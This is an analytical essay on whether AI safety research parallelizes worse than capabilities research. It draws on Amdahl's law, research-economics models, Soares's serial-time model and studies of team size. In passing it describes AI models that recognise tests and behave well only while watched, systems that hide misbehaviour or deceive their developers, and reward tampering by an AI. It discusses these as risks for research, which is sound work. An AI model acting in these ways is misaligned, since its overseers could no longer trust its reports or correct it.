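# Whether AI safety research is less parallelizable than capabilities research

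## Serial time, parallel work and what the question compares

AI safety research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and includes testing those systems, monitoring them and assessing their risks. Capabilities research aims to make them able to do more. Some researchers believe that safety research gains less than capabilities research from having many people or computers work on it at once. On this view, if a government paid for ten times as many researchers in both fields, more capable AI would arrive much sooner, but the knowledge of how to make it safe would arrive only somewhat sooner. Whether this is right bears on how fast AI ought to advance, because funding can add researchers and computers far more easily than it can add time.

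*The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks's book about why software projects run late, uses cotton picking and pregnancy to show how much tasks differ in whether adding people speeds them up. Twice as many pickers clear a field in about half the time, because no picker has to wait for another or even talk to one. A pregnancy takes nine months, and adding more women does not shorten it. Most work lies somewhere between the two. Brooks thought that many software tasks were closer to pregnancy, because programmers have to find and fix faults in sequence.

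A researcher-year is one researcher working for one year, whether alongside others or after them. Serial time is calendar time in which people can carry out, in order, steps that depend on one another. A hundred people working for one year and one person working for a hundred years both supply a hundred researcher-years, but the hundred people have only one year of serial time, while the one person has a hundred. When a reader of Soares's post *A note about differential technological development* (2022) asked for a definition of serial time, another offered "calendar years", as opposed to researcher-years. Work is parallelizable to the extent that having more people work on it at the same time finishes it sooner.

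A project's serial depth is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Suppose a drug company runs a five-year trial and needs the result to design a second five-year trial. The programme has a serial depth of ten years, however many patients the company enrols.

### Where one field ends and the other begins

Alignment research is the part of safety research aimed at making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Other safety research includes testing models for dangerous abilities, monitoring how they behave in use and estimating what could go wrong. Capabilities research includes designing better training methods and training larger models.

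The boundary between safety and capabilities research is not clear-cut. One reader of Soares's post observed that many techniques for supervising AI systems, such as training a model on human feedback or having models debate each other, also make the systems more capable if they work. Another asked whether hands-on alignment research that adds nothing to capabilities can exist even in principle. Sorting projects by their aim avoids some of this difficulty, but a single project can still advance both fields.

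Safety and capabilities research also each include both theory and engineering. One reader of Soares's post noticed that its examples all came from mathematics and theoretical work, which the reader considered unusually serial, and contrasted them with engineering, which sped up a great deal in wartime. If the reader is right, part of the apparent difference between safety and capabilities may come from how much theory and engineering each field contains.

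### What happens when the number of workers grows

The best-known model of the limits to dividing work comes from computing. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, argued against the then fashionable idea of getting more speed by linking many processors together. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed in production runs went on managing data, he reported, and this housekeeping appeared to be sequential by nature. His paper has no equations in it. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the formula that now carries Amdahl's name:

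speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Here s is the share of the work that has to run in sequence and N is the number of workers. If one worker takes one unit of time for the whole job, N workers still take s for the sequential part. They split the remaining 1 − s evenly, which takes (1 − s)/N. The speed-up is the old time, 1, divided by the new time, s + (1 − s)/N. As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s.

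A job that would take one person ten years, with s = 0.4, has four years of sequential work and six years that can be divided among workers. Ten workers finish it in 4.6 years, about 2.2 times as fast as one person. A thousand workers finish in four years and two days, about 2.5 times as fast, and adding more workers cannot bring the total below four years. With s = 0.1, ten workers finish the same job 5.3 times as fast as one person and a thousand finish it 9.9 times as fast, where the limit is ten times.

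Gustafson accepted the algebra but disputed its relevance. His group at Sandia National Laboratories had three physics programs with sequential shares between 0.4 and 0.8 percent. On 1,024 processors, the formula allows such programs a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200, but the group reported 1,016 to 1,021. The difference came from problem size. People with a bigger machine usually run a bigger problem on it, with a finer grid or more time steps, and the sequential part hardly grows.

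A research field probably behaves similarly when it expands. It takes up more questions, so its yearly output can grow almost in proportion to its headcount, while the answer to any one question comes only slightly sooner. The right version of the calculation therefore depends on what one wants from the field. If researchers must solve a particular safety problem before a particular AI system exists, Amdahl's version applies, because the size of the problem is fixed.

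The formula can also mislead because s is a share of the work, while deadlines are measured in years. Compare a project of 10 researcher-years, one of them sequential, with a project of 1,000 researcher-years, thirty of them sequential. The first has s = 0.1 and can go at most ten times as fast as with a lone researcher. The second has s = 0.03 and can go about 33 times as fast, so it is more parallelizable by Amdahl's measure. But it still takes at least thirty years, while the first can be finished in one. Safety research could likewise be more parallelizable than capabilities research and still finish later, if its longest chain of sequential work is longer.

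Economists who study research generally use a different model, in which the speed of progress is proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ is called the duplication exponent. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed if λ is 1, and less than doubles it if λ is below 1. The usual reason to expect a value below 1 is that researchers duplicate each other's work. Two teams that write the same paper add only one paper's worth of knowledge, as the economist Trammell (2026) notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. This effect is known as "stepping on toes", and *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring the returns to research, treats it as a sign that research effort does not easily run in parallel.

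Speed relative to a single worker comes out as follows under the two models:

| Workers | Amdahl, s = 0.1 | Amdahl, s = 0.4 | Duplication, λ = 0.5 | Duplication, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 32 | 178 |

A sequential share of 0.1 and a duplication exponent of 0.75 give nearly the same speed with ten workers, so watching a field grow only to that size would not reveal which model describes it. With a thousand workers, the two speeds differ by a factor of 18. In the duplication model, a large enough workforce can reach any speed.

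Trammell finds that implausible at the extreme. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over. He thinks this limit can shift, however, since a good enough simulator of the production line would let the engineers run many of those tests in parallel. In other formulas, returns diminish more gradually. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what rapid AI progress would mean for society, considers whether a growing population of AI researchers might take the most divisible tasks first, leaving less divisible ones for later arrivals. In its formula, the speed of progress rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, so each tenfold increase in researchers adds the same amount of speed instead of multiplying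 it.

Measuring λ is awkward, and the reason is visible in the equation that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as a field advances. If a field doubles its staff over twenty years but speeds up by only a third, its members may have duplicated one another's work, which would mean a low λ, or used up the easier problems, which would mean a high β. The historical record of staff and output is consistent with both explanations. The paper assumes λ = 0.75, following earlier work by economists.

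In neither model can an extra worker slow the work down. Brooks thought that extra workers often did, and his law, which he called an outrageous oversimplification, is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". There are two reasons for this. Somebody has to train the newcomers, which takes effort in proportion to their number. The workers also have to coordinate. If every part of the job needs separate coordination with every other part, n workers need n(n − 1)/2 links, which is one for two people, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred.

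His worked example has three people on a job that should take them four months. The first month's work takes two months, which leaves nine person-months of work and two months until the deadline. The manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so only the other two do planned work that month. The team also has to divide the job again into five parts and spend longer testing the combined result. A month before the deadline, well over seven person-months of work remain for five people, and the project is as late as if the manager had hired nobody.

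The example is about a single team with a near deadline. A research field that recruits over a decade has time for new researchers' work to make up for the time spent training them, and it can let groups work without much contact, though they will duplicate more work. Brooks's law is therefore a stronger argument against a sudden, late rush of recruits than against steady growth.

### Four ways to get research done in time

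Adding workers is only one way to have an answer by a given date. Faster workers, better workers and a later deadline can also help. Ten ordinary workers need 4.6 years for the ten-year job with four sequential years. One worker who does everything ten times as fast needs one year, because the extra speed also applies to the sequential steps. A worker with better judgment about which steps are worth taking might eliminate half of the sequential work, cutting the minimum from four years to two. Postponing the deadline gives more calendar time without changing the research.

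Only the first of these is parallelization. They are easy to confuse when the workers are AI systems, because a company with more computing power might use it to run more copies of a model or might have hardware that runs each copy faster. Trammell writes that more computing power allows more experiments side by side, but that shortening any one experiment takes a technical advance such as faster chips. He treats improvement in AI researchers' judgement, or "research taste", as another separate channel. So a person can believe that safety research is deeply serial and still expect AI to speed it up enormously, provided the AI researchers are fast or good and not just numerous. Faster thinking helps less where the delay is in the experiment, since a month-long training run takes a month however fast the researcher thinks.

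### The comparative claim and the absolute claim

People who call safety research "serial" may mean that it parallelizes badly (the absolute claim) or that it parallelizes less well than capabilities research (the comparative claim). Yudkowsky (2013) made the comparative claim in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* ("FAI" is friendly AI, meaning AI that is safe for humanity). The post *Economic growth and parallelization of work* restates his claim as saying that safety work probably depends more on insights that build on one another than AI work in general does. Soares's post mainly makes the absolute claim, that alignment needs a great deal of serial time. One reader asked him whether he had a similar model for building a powerful AI, aligned or not. Without such a model, the absolute claim doesn't settle whether safety research is less parallelizable than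 capabilities research.

The two claims bear on different decisions. A funder who wonders whether hiring more safety researchers will help needs the absolute one. If λ in safety research is 0.5, ten times the staff brings 3.2 times the speed, and what happens in capabilities research makes no difference to that figure. The comparative claim matters when something pushes both fields at once, as a boom or a fall in the price of computing would. Suppose both workforces grow tenfold, with λ at 0.5 in safety and 0.75 in capabilities. Safety research then goes 3.2 times as fast and capabilities research 5.6 times as fast, so capabilities research gains on safety research by a factor of about 1.8. If λ is 0.5 in both fields, each speeds up equally and neither gains on the other, although both parallelize badly. (The exponents are illustrations; nobody has measured them for these two fields separately.)

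Interest in the comparison goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that the order and timing of technologies matter even if people will eventually develop every feasible one whatever a policymaker does. He concluded that one should pay attention to how fast dangerous and protective technologies advance relative to each other. *Differential technological development* collects his statements of this idea.

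Other claims are often made alongside these two, but none of them implies either. Safety research may be harder, in the sense of needing more researcher-years in total, and still divide well among many people, as picking a very large field of cotton does. It may also be more neglected, in which case new recruits would speed it up more even if the exponent were the same. At λ = 0.75, a hundred recruits speed up a research field of a hundred people by 68% and one of ten thousand by less than 1%. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly argued that the chip industry was much more likely to have already used up its gains from parallel work, because semiconductor research was saturated with money and safety research was not.

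Safety results may also be harder to check, but people can still work side by side on a thousand small problems whose answers are hard to judge. Slow checking does lengthen the chain of steps if each result has to be checked before the next step can begin. Finally, safety research may be harder to automate, which is different from being harder to divide. A machine can easily do a long calculation in which each line depends on the one before, though the work can't be split among many machines. A thousand interviews can be divided among a thousand interviewers even if no machine can conduct one.

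## The argument that safety research needs more time in sequence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, briefly compared work on friendly AI in his 2013 post with work on "unfriendly AI", meaning equally powerful AI whose goals are not good for humanity. He thought work on friendly AI looked "mathier and more insight-based", and that people could more easily cobble unfriendly AI together from lots of pieces. He added that unfriendly AI probably gained more from brute computing power. He also drew a conclusion about economic growth, but one can accept his comparison without it.

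He gave little argument for the claim, but someone might believe it because capabilities are easier to measure than good goals. A company that only wants a more capable system can tell when it has one, because the system scores higher on some task. One team can improve the memory, another the search procedure and a third the training data, and the company can keep whatever raises the score without knowing why it works. With enough computing power, it can also try thousands of designs and keep the best. As an extreme case, a reader of Soares's later post argued that if the first superintelligence came out of a genetic algorithm, which breeds many candidate programs and keeps the fittest, its makers would probably have built it with no idea what was inside. Someone who wants a system to have good goals has no comparable score, since a system with bad goals may still behave well on every test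 its makers think of.

One reader asked in 2013 whether friendly and unfriendly AI wouldn't use the same methods and differ only in their goals. They quite possibly would, but a friendly AI project would then have to work out the goals in addition to doing everything the unfriendly project does. Yudkowsky's claim is about that additional work.

### Stable goals and the right goals

Yudkowsky thought that if humanity failed to get friendly AI, the most likely reason would be the serial depth of one problem, which he called stable self-improvement. An AI that can write software might rewrite itself, and the new version might do the same. For the last version to share the goals of the first, every rewrite has to preserve them. If each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of doing so, the chance that a thousand rewrites all preserve the goals is about 37%. An AI would therefore have to be almost certain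 that its successor would share its goals before each rewrite.

The obvious way to be that certain is to prove it, but Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system able to express arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An AI that trusts only what it can prove will therefore have trouble proving that a successor using the same rules of reasoning will reach only true conclusions. A thousand engineers would not help much with this until somebody found a better way to state the problem.

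The other problem, which Yudkowsky mentioned as a possible addition, was giving the AI the right goals in the first place. Nobody can write down a complete list of what people care about, and simple substitutes go wrong when a powerful system pursues them. An AI told to maximise people's reported satisfaction could do it by tampering with the reports.

One reader thought Yudkowsky had ranked the two problems in the wrong order. The reader argued that stable self-improvement was a technical problem, and the world had plenty of technical talent to recruit, whereas putting goals into an AI was closer to philosophy, where there was much less untapped talent. The reader also suggested a way to avoid the problem of stable self-improvement. If researchers found a general enough way to transfer goals, an AI could design a completely new successor and pass its goals on to it. The longest chain of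 research would then have little to do with the mathematics of self-reference.

Both problems come from a scenario in which people design an AI that then redesigns itself. Companies instead train language models on huge amounts of human writing, and they usually train the successors themselves. A forum essay, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, argues that some of the earlier concerns do not apply to such models. Its author has become more optimistic over the last half-decade, mainly because of the models' properties and progress in aligning them. Measuring difficulty in person-years, the essay places AI safety above the steam engine and probably below the Apollo programme. The author guesses that the field has done 10% to 20% of the work, but doubts that the rest will be finished in time. A total in person-years cannot show whether it will be, because it leaves out how much of the remaining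 work must be done in sequence.

### Soares's model

Nate Soares, who was running Yudkowsky's institute in 2022, illustrated that missing quantity with hypothetical numbers. In his example, alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 come in separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thought it more realistic to picture 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, so 18,000 researcher-years of work would yield 900 useful ones. The other 100 researcher-years form four chains of 25 years each, and nobody can finish any chain in less than 25 years.

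The four chains have to run side by side for his example to work, since running them one after another would take a century. The project's serial depth is therefore 25 years. One researcher working alone would need 1,000 years, so even an unlimited workforce can go at most 40 times as fast. By Amdahl's formula, the project would take at least 25 years even though only 2.5% of the work is sequential.

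Now suppose advanced AI is 26 years away. Four good researchers who start today will finish with a year to spare. But suppose somebody's work completes all 900 years of the divisible research and also brings advanced AI forward by two years. Soares called such a trade a death sentence, because the four researchers would then finish a year too late.

That result depends heavily on the number 26. Even after losing two years, the chains would be complete if AI were forty years away, and they would be incomplete even without the loss if it were twenty. The loss matters only if AI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. Someone who thought AI equally likely to arrive at any time in the next fifty years would put the chance of that at 4%. That is a large risk if human survival is at stake, but it is far from certain death.

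Soares presented the figures as a simplification of his more complex model, but he thought 25 years was optimistic. He had in mind that researchers might have to replace the field's basic concepts three times before they could see the problem clearly, which would allow about eight years for each round.

Whatever numbers are used, the model also assumes that the right four people are already working on the right four problems, that they will think at human speed until the end, and that partial success counts for nothing. It further assumes that none of the 900 years of divisible work shortens a chain, for example through an experiment that saves a theorist from spending three years on a wrong idea. One commenter doubted that funders could separate the two kinds of work so neatly, because knowing which long problems deserve 25 years of work may depend on the results of the divisible research.

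### Which safety work divides well

Soares's rule of thumb is that safety work is easy to divide among researchers when it is close to observing how existing systems behave, and hard to divide when it needs a good theoretical framework first. His clearest example of divisible work was a kind of psychology of AI, in which many people could study one mind and come to understand it fairly well if they had comprehensible AI systems and good tools for looking inside them. He doubted that things would get that far. His clearest example of serial work was finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and optimisation. Most alignment research of the time fell somewhere in between.

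On this scale, evaluations belong near the divisible end. An evaluation tests whether a model can or will do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack or deceive its user. A hundred teams can write tests for the same model without waiting for one another, and their combined results cover more than any single team's could. It is harder to work out what a good result means. If a model can recognise a test and behave differently during it, another hundred tests of the same type add little, and somebody has to think of a new type.

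Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from the computations inside it, becomes easier to parallelize as it matures. One commenter on Soares's post suggested that some of it has to happen in order, such as finding out how to interpret a given kind of network at all. Once a method works, people or programs can apply it to thousands of parts of a network at once. As an example of interpretability having to wait for better systems, the commenter said that the pattern detectors inside a small network trained on handwritten digits are not interpretable, whereas those inside a much deeper network trained on photographs mostly are. If that holds more widely, some safety research cannot begin until capabilities research has produced a suitable system to study, and a year without such a system is less useful to safety researchers than a year with one.

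Research on oversight methods, such as human feedback and debate, is partly parallelizable. Different teams can try different methods, or the same method on different tasks. But each team has to train a model, see how it gets around the supervision, change the method and train again. Each step usually takes weeks or months, so the chain is much shorter than one of Soares's. It is harder to find out this way whether a method will still work once the model's knowledge exceeds that of its supervisors, because researchers can only imitate that situation until it arrives.

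Theoretical work is among the hardest safety research to parallelize. A participant in a related discussion explained that the lead researcher on a conceptual project works from intuitions that are hard to share, so assistants cannot take over much of the work. Soares also says that the best-known alignment theorists don't speed each other up. He sees no synergy between Yudkowsky's programme and that of Paul Christiano, another leading theorist, and says that each newcomer with an original vision goes in yet another direction. He guessed that support staff and one or two like-minded colleagues might double such a researcher's speed.

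*How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a 2023 discussion thread, takes Soares's view of theory for granted and asks for ways round it. One option is to have many theorists work separately on the same problem. If each of twenty theorists has an independent 5% chance of solving it within ten years, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. The chance would be lower if they shared the same training and blind spots. Still, Soares's model omits the benefit of repeated attempts because it gives every chain a fixed length. If the length depends partly on luck, more attempts shorten the expected wait, but not below the time that even the luckiest theorist needs.

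### The argument as premises

Combining Yudkowsky's claim with Soares's model gives an argument with four premises:

1. Making advanced AI safe requires concepts that nobody has yet.
2. Researchers have to find these concepts in sequence, because each builds on the one before, and extra researchers hardly shorten the sequence.
3. Building advanced AI requires fewer new concepts.
4. The sequence is long compared with the time left before somebody builds advanced AI.

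Premises 1 to 3 support the comparative claim, while the warning that time will run out rests on premises 1, 2 and 4. The warning could be right even if capabilities research were equally serial, as long as it had fewer steps left. Both conclusions need premise 1, because if no concepts are missing, there is no sequence to wait for. Soares supports premise 2 mainly with episodes from the history of mathematics and physics, such as Einstein's work on general relativity.

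Supporters of premise 1 think that current methods would not meet even the very low standard set by Yudkowsky, who would accept a powerful AI that carried out one crucial engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The premise does not demand mathematical proof that an AI is safe. When a commenter dismissed work on "provable alignment", a defender of Soares quoted Yudkowsky's standard and replied that hardly any theorist was trying to prove that a system is aligned.

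### Whether a working craft would be enough

Medieval masons built cathedrals without a theory of mechanics. They relied on rules that had worked on earlier buildings and changed the rules when a vault cracked. Several critics think alignment could also progress by trial and error, without an underlying theory.

One commenter found Soares's argument persuasive only if success requires a comprehensive theory. The commenter suggested that a "craft" of alignment might be good enough for systems within a certain range of ability. Developers would use today's aligned systems to help extend the craft to somewhat more capable ones, build those, and repeat. The craft would always have to stay ahead of the systems developers were about to build, a condition the commenter called "alignment escape velocity." The commenter expected at least a few years between AI at the level of a not very bright person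 and AI at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, which would leave room for several rounds. If the craft fell behind, developers would have to agree not to build anything they could not yet align.

The craft also has to proceed partly in sequence, because nobody can learn from a system's failures before the system exists. Suppose that a new generation of AI arrives every four months and that it takes six months to study one and adapt the methods. Alignment then loses two months per generation and is a year behind after six. If the study takes three months, alignment never falls behind. On this view, whether alignment keeps up depends on how long each round of study takes compared with the gap between generations. It doesn't depend on a 25-year chain of work, and a developer can always restore the balance by waiting for the study to finish.

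AI laboratories have planned along these lines for some time. In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align superintelligence in stages. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from the same year, describes a similar plan as the laboratories' best guess. They would push methods such as training on human feedback as far as possible, use smarter AI systems to strengthen human supervision, and have minimally aligned systems help with alignment research when time was short. The essay criticizes the field's progress but calls this probably the closest thing anyone had to a plausible plan.

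The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked out a more careful version in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) and in a talk at Anthropic that April (*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*). He divides alignment research by how people can check it. He is especially optimistic about automating the part that experiments or formal methods can check. He calls the rest conceptual alignment research, where people have to rely much more on judgement. He proposes having AI systems do a huge amount of the checkable work first, then using the results to automate the conceptual work safely. He thinks this has a real chance of succeeding but could plausibly fail at any of several points.

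Carlsmith can accept premise 1. Even if the concepts are missing, his plan still works if the craft lasts long enough for trustworthy AI systems to find them. Those systems would work through the sequence at their own speed, so the model's assumption that the workers think at human speed would no longer hold. This helps only if the checkable work is enough to make an AI trustworthy on questions where people can't easily check its answers. That is a large step, and most of the objections are to it.

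*OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce*, a commentary on the 2023 announcement, objected that a human-level alignment researcher would also be a human-level capabilities researcher, because alignment draws on general skills and knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares have more recently gone further, arguing that a merely human-level AI could not solve alignment. They think only an AI that surpassed humanity's geniuses could, and that nobody should trust such an AI until they have solved alignment.

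One of their critics replied that instead of a genius, developers need only AI agents they can trust with research tasks that would take a person a year. Developers could run thousands of these agents, which together might outdo any individual genius, and the critic saw no reason why a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher should suddenly want to take over. This seems right about the copies' motives, but it assumes that the original is trustworthy. If a test has missed a flaw in one copy, every other copy has the same flaw.

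The underlying disagreement is about whether skills learned on some AI systems carry over to different ones. Soares expects what he calls a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new situations while its good behaviour does not. Methods that worked on every earlier system would then fail together, and researchers might not get a second chance. A commenter called this a remnant of an older belief that AI would leap from harmless to overwhelming almost overnight. The commenter thought that actual progress had been slower and smoother, and that people who reason from first principles without feedback from reality tend to get things badly wrong.

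Another critic compared alignment to bridge-building, where engineers learn from a collapse and build the next bridge better. The critic argued that no single failure would be final. Training a new model takes a lot of capital, the model improves fairly slowly during training, and progress from one model to the next has been smooth, so no new model should gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world.

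The comparison fails for testing, because an inspector's presence doesn't change the load a bridge can carry, whereas a capable model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. A critic of OpenAI's earlier plan argued that its metrics seemed unlikely to work on systems with an incentive to deceive their developers. Smooth progress helps only if developers can see each generation's failures. When a model has learned to hide its misbehaviour, they don't know what to fix, and the craft looks better than it is.

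Some people who favour experiments also doubt that theorists can work out the missing concepts in advance. A participant in the related discussion thought much existing conceptual work was confused because theorists had no real examples of planning or agency in machines to check their ideas against. Another participant agreed about the confusion but thought researchers could find examples in small networks and well-chosen toy problems. Both thought Evan Hubinger and colleagues had done good conceptual work that didn't depend on advanced systems when they analysed how a trained network might come to pursue a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. So theorists can sometimes get ahead of the technology, though a single agreed example is little evidence of how often they do.

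Premise 1 is probably too strong as a claim about every future system. Developers have made language models far more obedient and useful with methods they do not fully understand, and similar methods could work for several more generations. The premise is much more plausible for systems that know more than their supervisors and can tell when they are being watched, because trial and error then gives misleading results. Even for those systems, a new technique for catching concealed behaviour might be enough without a general theory of minds. Someone who expects one large step between generations, or hidden failures, has good reason to accept the premise, and little reason otherwise.

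### The missing figures for building AI

Even if premise 1 is true, the implications of Soares's model depend greatly on figures for building advanced AI, which it doesn't include. Suppose building such AI takes 26,000 researcher-years and 1,000 people are working on it. If the work divides perfectly, it takes Soares's 26 years. Doubling the staff cuts this to 13 years, when the alignment chains are only about half finished. If the work instead contains a 26-year chain of its own, doubling the staff saves no time, and alignment still finishes a year before advanced AI is built.

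The reader who had asked Soares for such figures concluded that people whose research helps both fields do little harm if they only advance the divisible part of capabilities work, because the serial part would still determine when advanced AI arrives. The reader also suspected Soares would say that building AI had few serial years left, if any. Similarly, many researchers already believed that current methods would lead to advanced AI without any fundamentally new insight into intelligence. That belief is the strongest form of premise 3, and the model assumes it without giving figures for it.

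Another exchange in the thread suggests why the fields might differ. A defender of Soares replied to the reader who had remarked that his examples were all theoretical, saying that this was no coincidence. The defender argued that alignment was very far from being a well-specified engineering problem, because nobody knew what solving it would involve even in principle. Once a field has a framework that answers that question, the defender wrote, an enormous amount of engineering talent can work in parallel to implement ideas, make small improvements and reach agreed targets.

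If the defender is right, the schedule is tighter than in Soares's model, where the 900 years of divisible work can go on alongside the four chains. If engineers can't begin until the framework is finished, their five years come after the theorists' 25, and the minimum rises from 25 years to 30. With advanced AI 26 years away, alignment would be four years late even if nobody sped anything up. The true minimum is presumably between 25 and 30 years, because engineers can build testing tools and collect data without a complete theory, but would have to redo some of that work when the theory changed.

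The reply also implies that how serial a field is depends on its stage of development. Safety research would be more serial than capabilities research for as long as it lacked a framework and capabilities research had one. Thousands of AI developers can work at once on using bigger networks, more data and more computing power. If that approach stopped producing gains, capabilities researchers would need a new idea too, and hiring would help them less. If the craft of alignment turned out to be good enough, safety research would already have its framework, and most of the remaining work could be divided among as many people as funders were willing to pay.

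## Whether scientific insight can be hurried by adding people

Premise 2, that researchers must find the missing concepts in order and that extra people hardly shorten the wait, is partly a claim about how science works. Soares thinks results like Einstein's general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry are very hard to get unless a researcher withdraws for a few years to rework the basic concepts. He also quotes the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. In Soares's reading, one generation builds up technique around a slightly wrong framing, and the next has enough technique to see the problem and is young enough to try something else.

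Einstein and Grothendieck worked less alone than this suggests. In 1907 Einstein had the idea that led to general relativity, which he finished in 1915. In 1912 he realised that he needed a geometry of curved spaces, and his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, pointed him to an existing one. An expert at his side in 1907 might have saved him years, or might have been no use because Einstein didn't yet know what to ask for. Grothendieck did most of the relevant work in the 1960s, before his years of seclusion, at the centre of a busy seminar outside Paris where colleagues and students developed his ideas and wrote up thousands of pages. Planck's remark is about how long scientists take to accept an idea, which is separate from how long it takes someone to have it.

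Cases like these can show that some advances took one person many years, but not how common such advances are, since people tend to remember the dramatic ones. They also can't show that more people would have made no difference. Testing that requires comparing similar problems or fields that had different numbers of people working on them, which a few studies come close to doing.

### When a leading scientist dies

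In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) used data from the life sciences to test Planck's remark. They identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. To find the small subfields in which each had been publishing, they used an algorithm that compares the content of papers and ignores citations and collaborations. They then compared these subfields with similar ones whose eminent researchers had survived.

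After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield. Outsiders who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more, and within five years this increase offset the collaborators' decline. The outsiders' gain was largest among the most influential papers. They published about 38% more papers in the top 1% by citations, while their output in the bottom quarter did not detectably change. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on ideas from elsewhere, and mostly did not build on the star's work.

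So the people who could move these subfields forward were already around while the star was alive, but they were working on something else. Few of the stars had controlled grants or journals, and Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. The surge was about 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited stars and about 4% after the deaths of the others. It also seemed weaker where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels, although some of these comparisons are statistically uncertain.

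This is evidence both for and against premise 2. A field can need years to change direction, and hiring more people who share the leader's approach may not speed up the change. But the thinking itself didn't require all those years, and a funder who had paid outsiders to enter earlier might have shortened the wait. The newcomers came from other fields, so the field didn't have to train a new generation first.

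The study is weaker evidence about speed than its title suggests. The newcomers did not publish more in total, because their new papers replaced ones they would have written elsewhere. Biomedicine in this period was also mostly what historians call normal science, in which researchers work within a shared framework. Earlier studies of the great revolutions Planck had in mind found little evidence that older scientists accept new ideas more slowly than younger ones. Nobody seems to have repeated the study in mathematics or physics, where teams are often much smaller or much larger, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results there.

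### Larger teams and larger fields

Researchers have also studied whether big teams have fewer new ideas. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products and concluded that small teams disrupt science while large teams develop it. According to Times Higher Education's *Small research teams produce ‘riskier, more disruptive science’*, they found that papers by one author were as likely to be highly cited as papers by five, but 72% more likely to count as disruptive. Measured disruption fell by 70 percentage points between teams of one and teams of fifty.

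Everything depends on the measurement. The disruption index looks at later papers and asks whether they cite a given paper alone or together with the older work it relied on:

disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. If a discovery makes the older work obsolete, F should be large and B small.

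Suppose ten later papers cite a given paper, four of them also cite something from its reference list, and another 90 papers cite only the references. The paper's score is (6 − 4)/100, or 0.02. If the same paper had a longer reference list, two more of the ten might also cite something on it, and the number of papers citing only the references might rise to 190. The score would then be (4 − 6)/200, or −0.01, although the discovery is the same.

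Papers by larger teams cite more references. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) examined 47 million papers and randomly deleted references from those by larger teams until their lists were as short as those of single authors. Disruption then rose with team size instead of falling. They also built a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. The mean score on this index rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index identifies prize-winning papers and other recognised breakthroughs much better than the old one.

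That last test may unfairly favor the new index. Famous papers are heavily cited, and a heavily cited paper will usually outscore its individual references, whether or not it replaced them. Huang and Xie showed that the length of the reference list alone could not explain their result, but fame might explain part of it. They also make no causal claim, since large teams may have more money or choose different topics.

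Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, found that larger teams were only very slightly less disruptive. They analyzed papers from 2000 to 2005 in all 60 ways they thought defensible, comparing each author's papers with the same author's other papers so that creative people's preference for small teams would not distort the result. Larger teams were less disruptive in 58 of the 60 versions, but going from two authors to seven lowered the score by only about 5% of a standard deviation. The gap between a typical author and one in the top tenth was 30% of a standard deviation. Leibel and Bornmann concluded that small and large teams contribute about equally in practice, although they assumed that the index measures disruption. A few months earlier, Wu co-wrote a follow-up to the 2019 study, *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*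 (2025), whose title restates the original finding.

The 2019 study compared team sizes, so even if its result had held up, it would not have shown that adding people fails to speed up insight. A thousand researchers can work in twenty teams of fifty or in five hundred pairs. Evans himself recommends a form of parallel work. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, he advises funders to act like venture capitalists and back many small, largely disconnected efforts, most of which will fail.

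Evidence about the size of whole fields is more relevant to the question. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Johan Chu and Evans (2021) studied about 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a subject published more papers, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already famous, and new papers were less likely to become famous. Chu and Evans think readers who face too many papers rely on the well-known ones, so good new ideas have trouble getting noticed.

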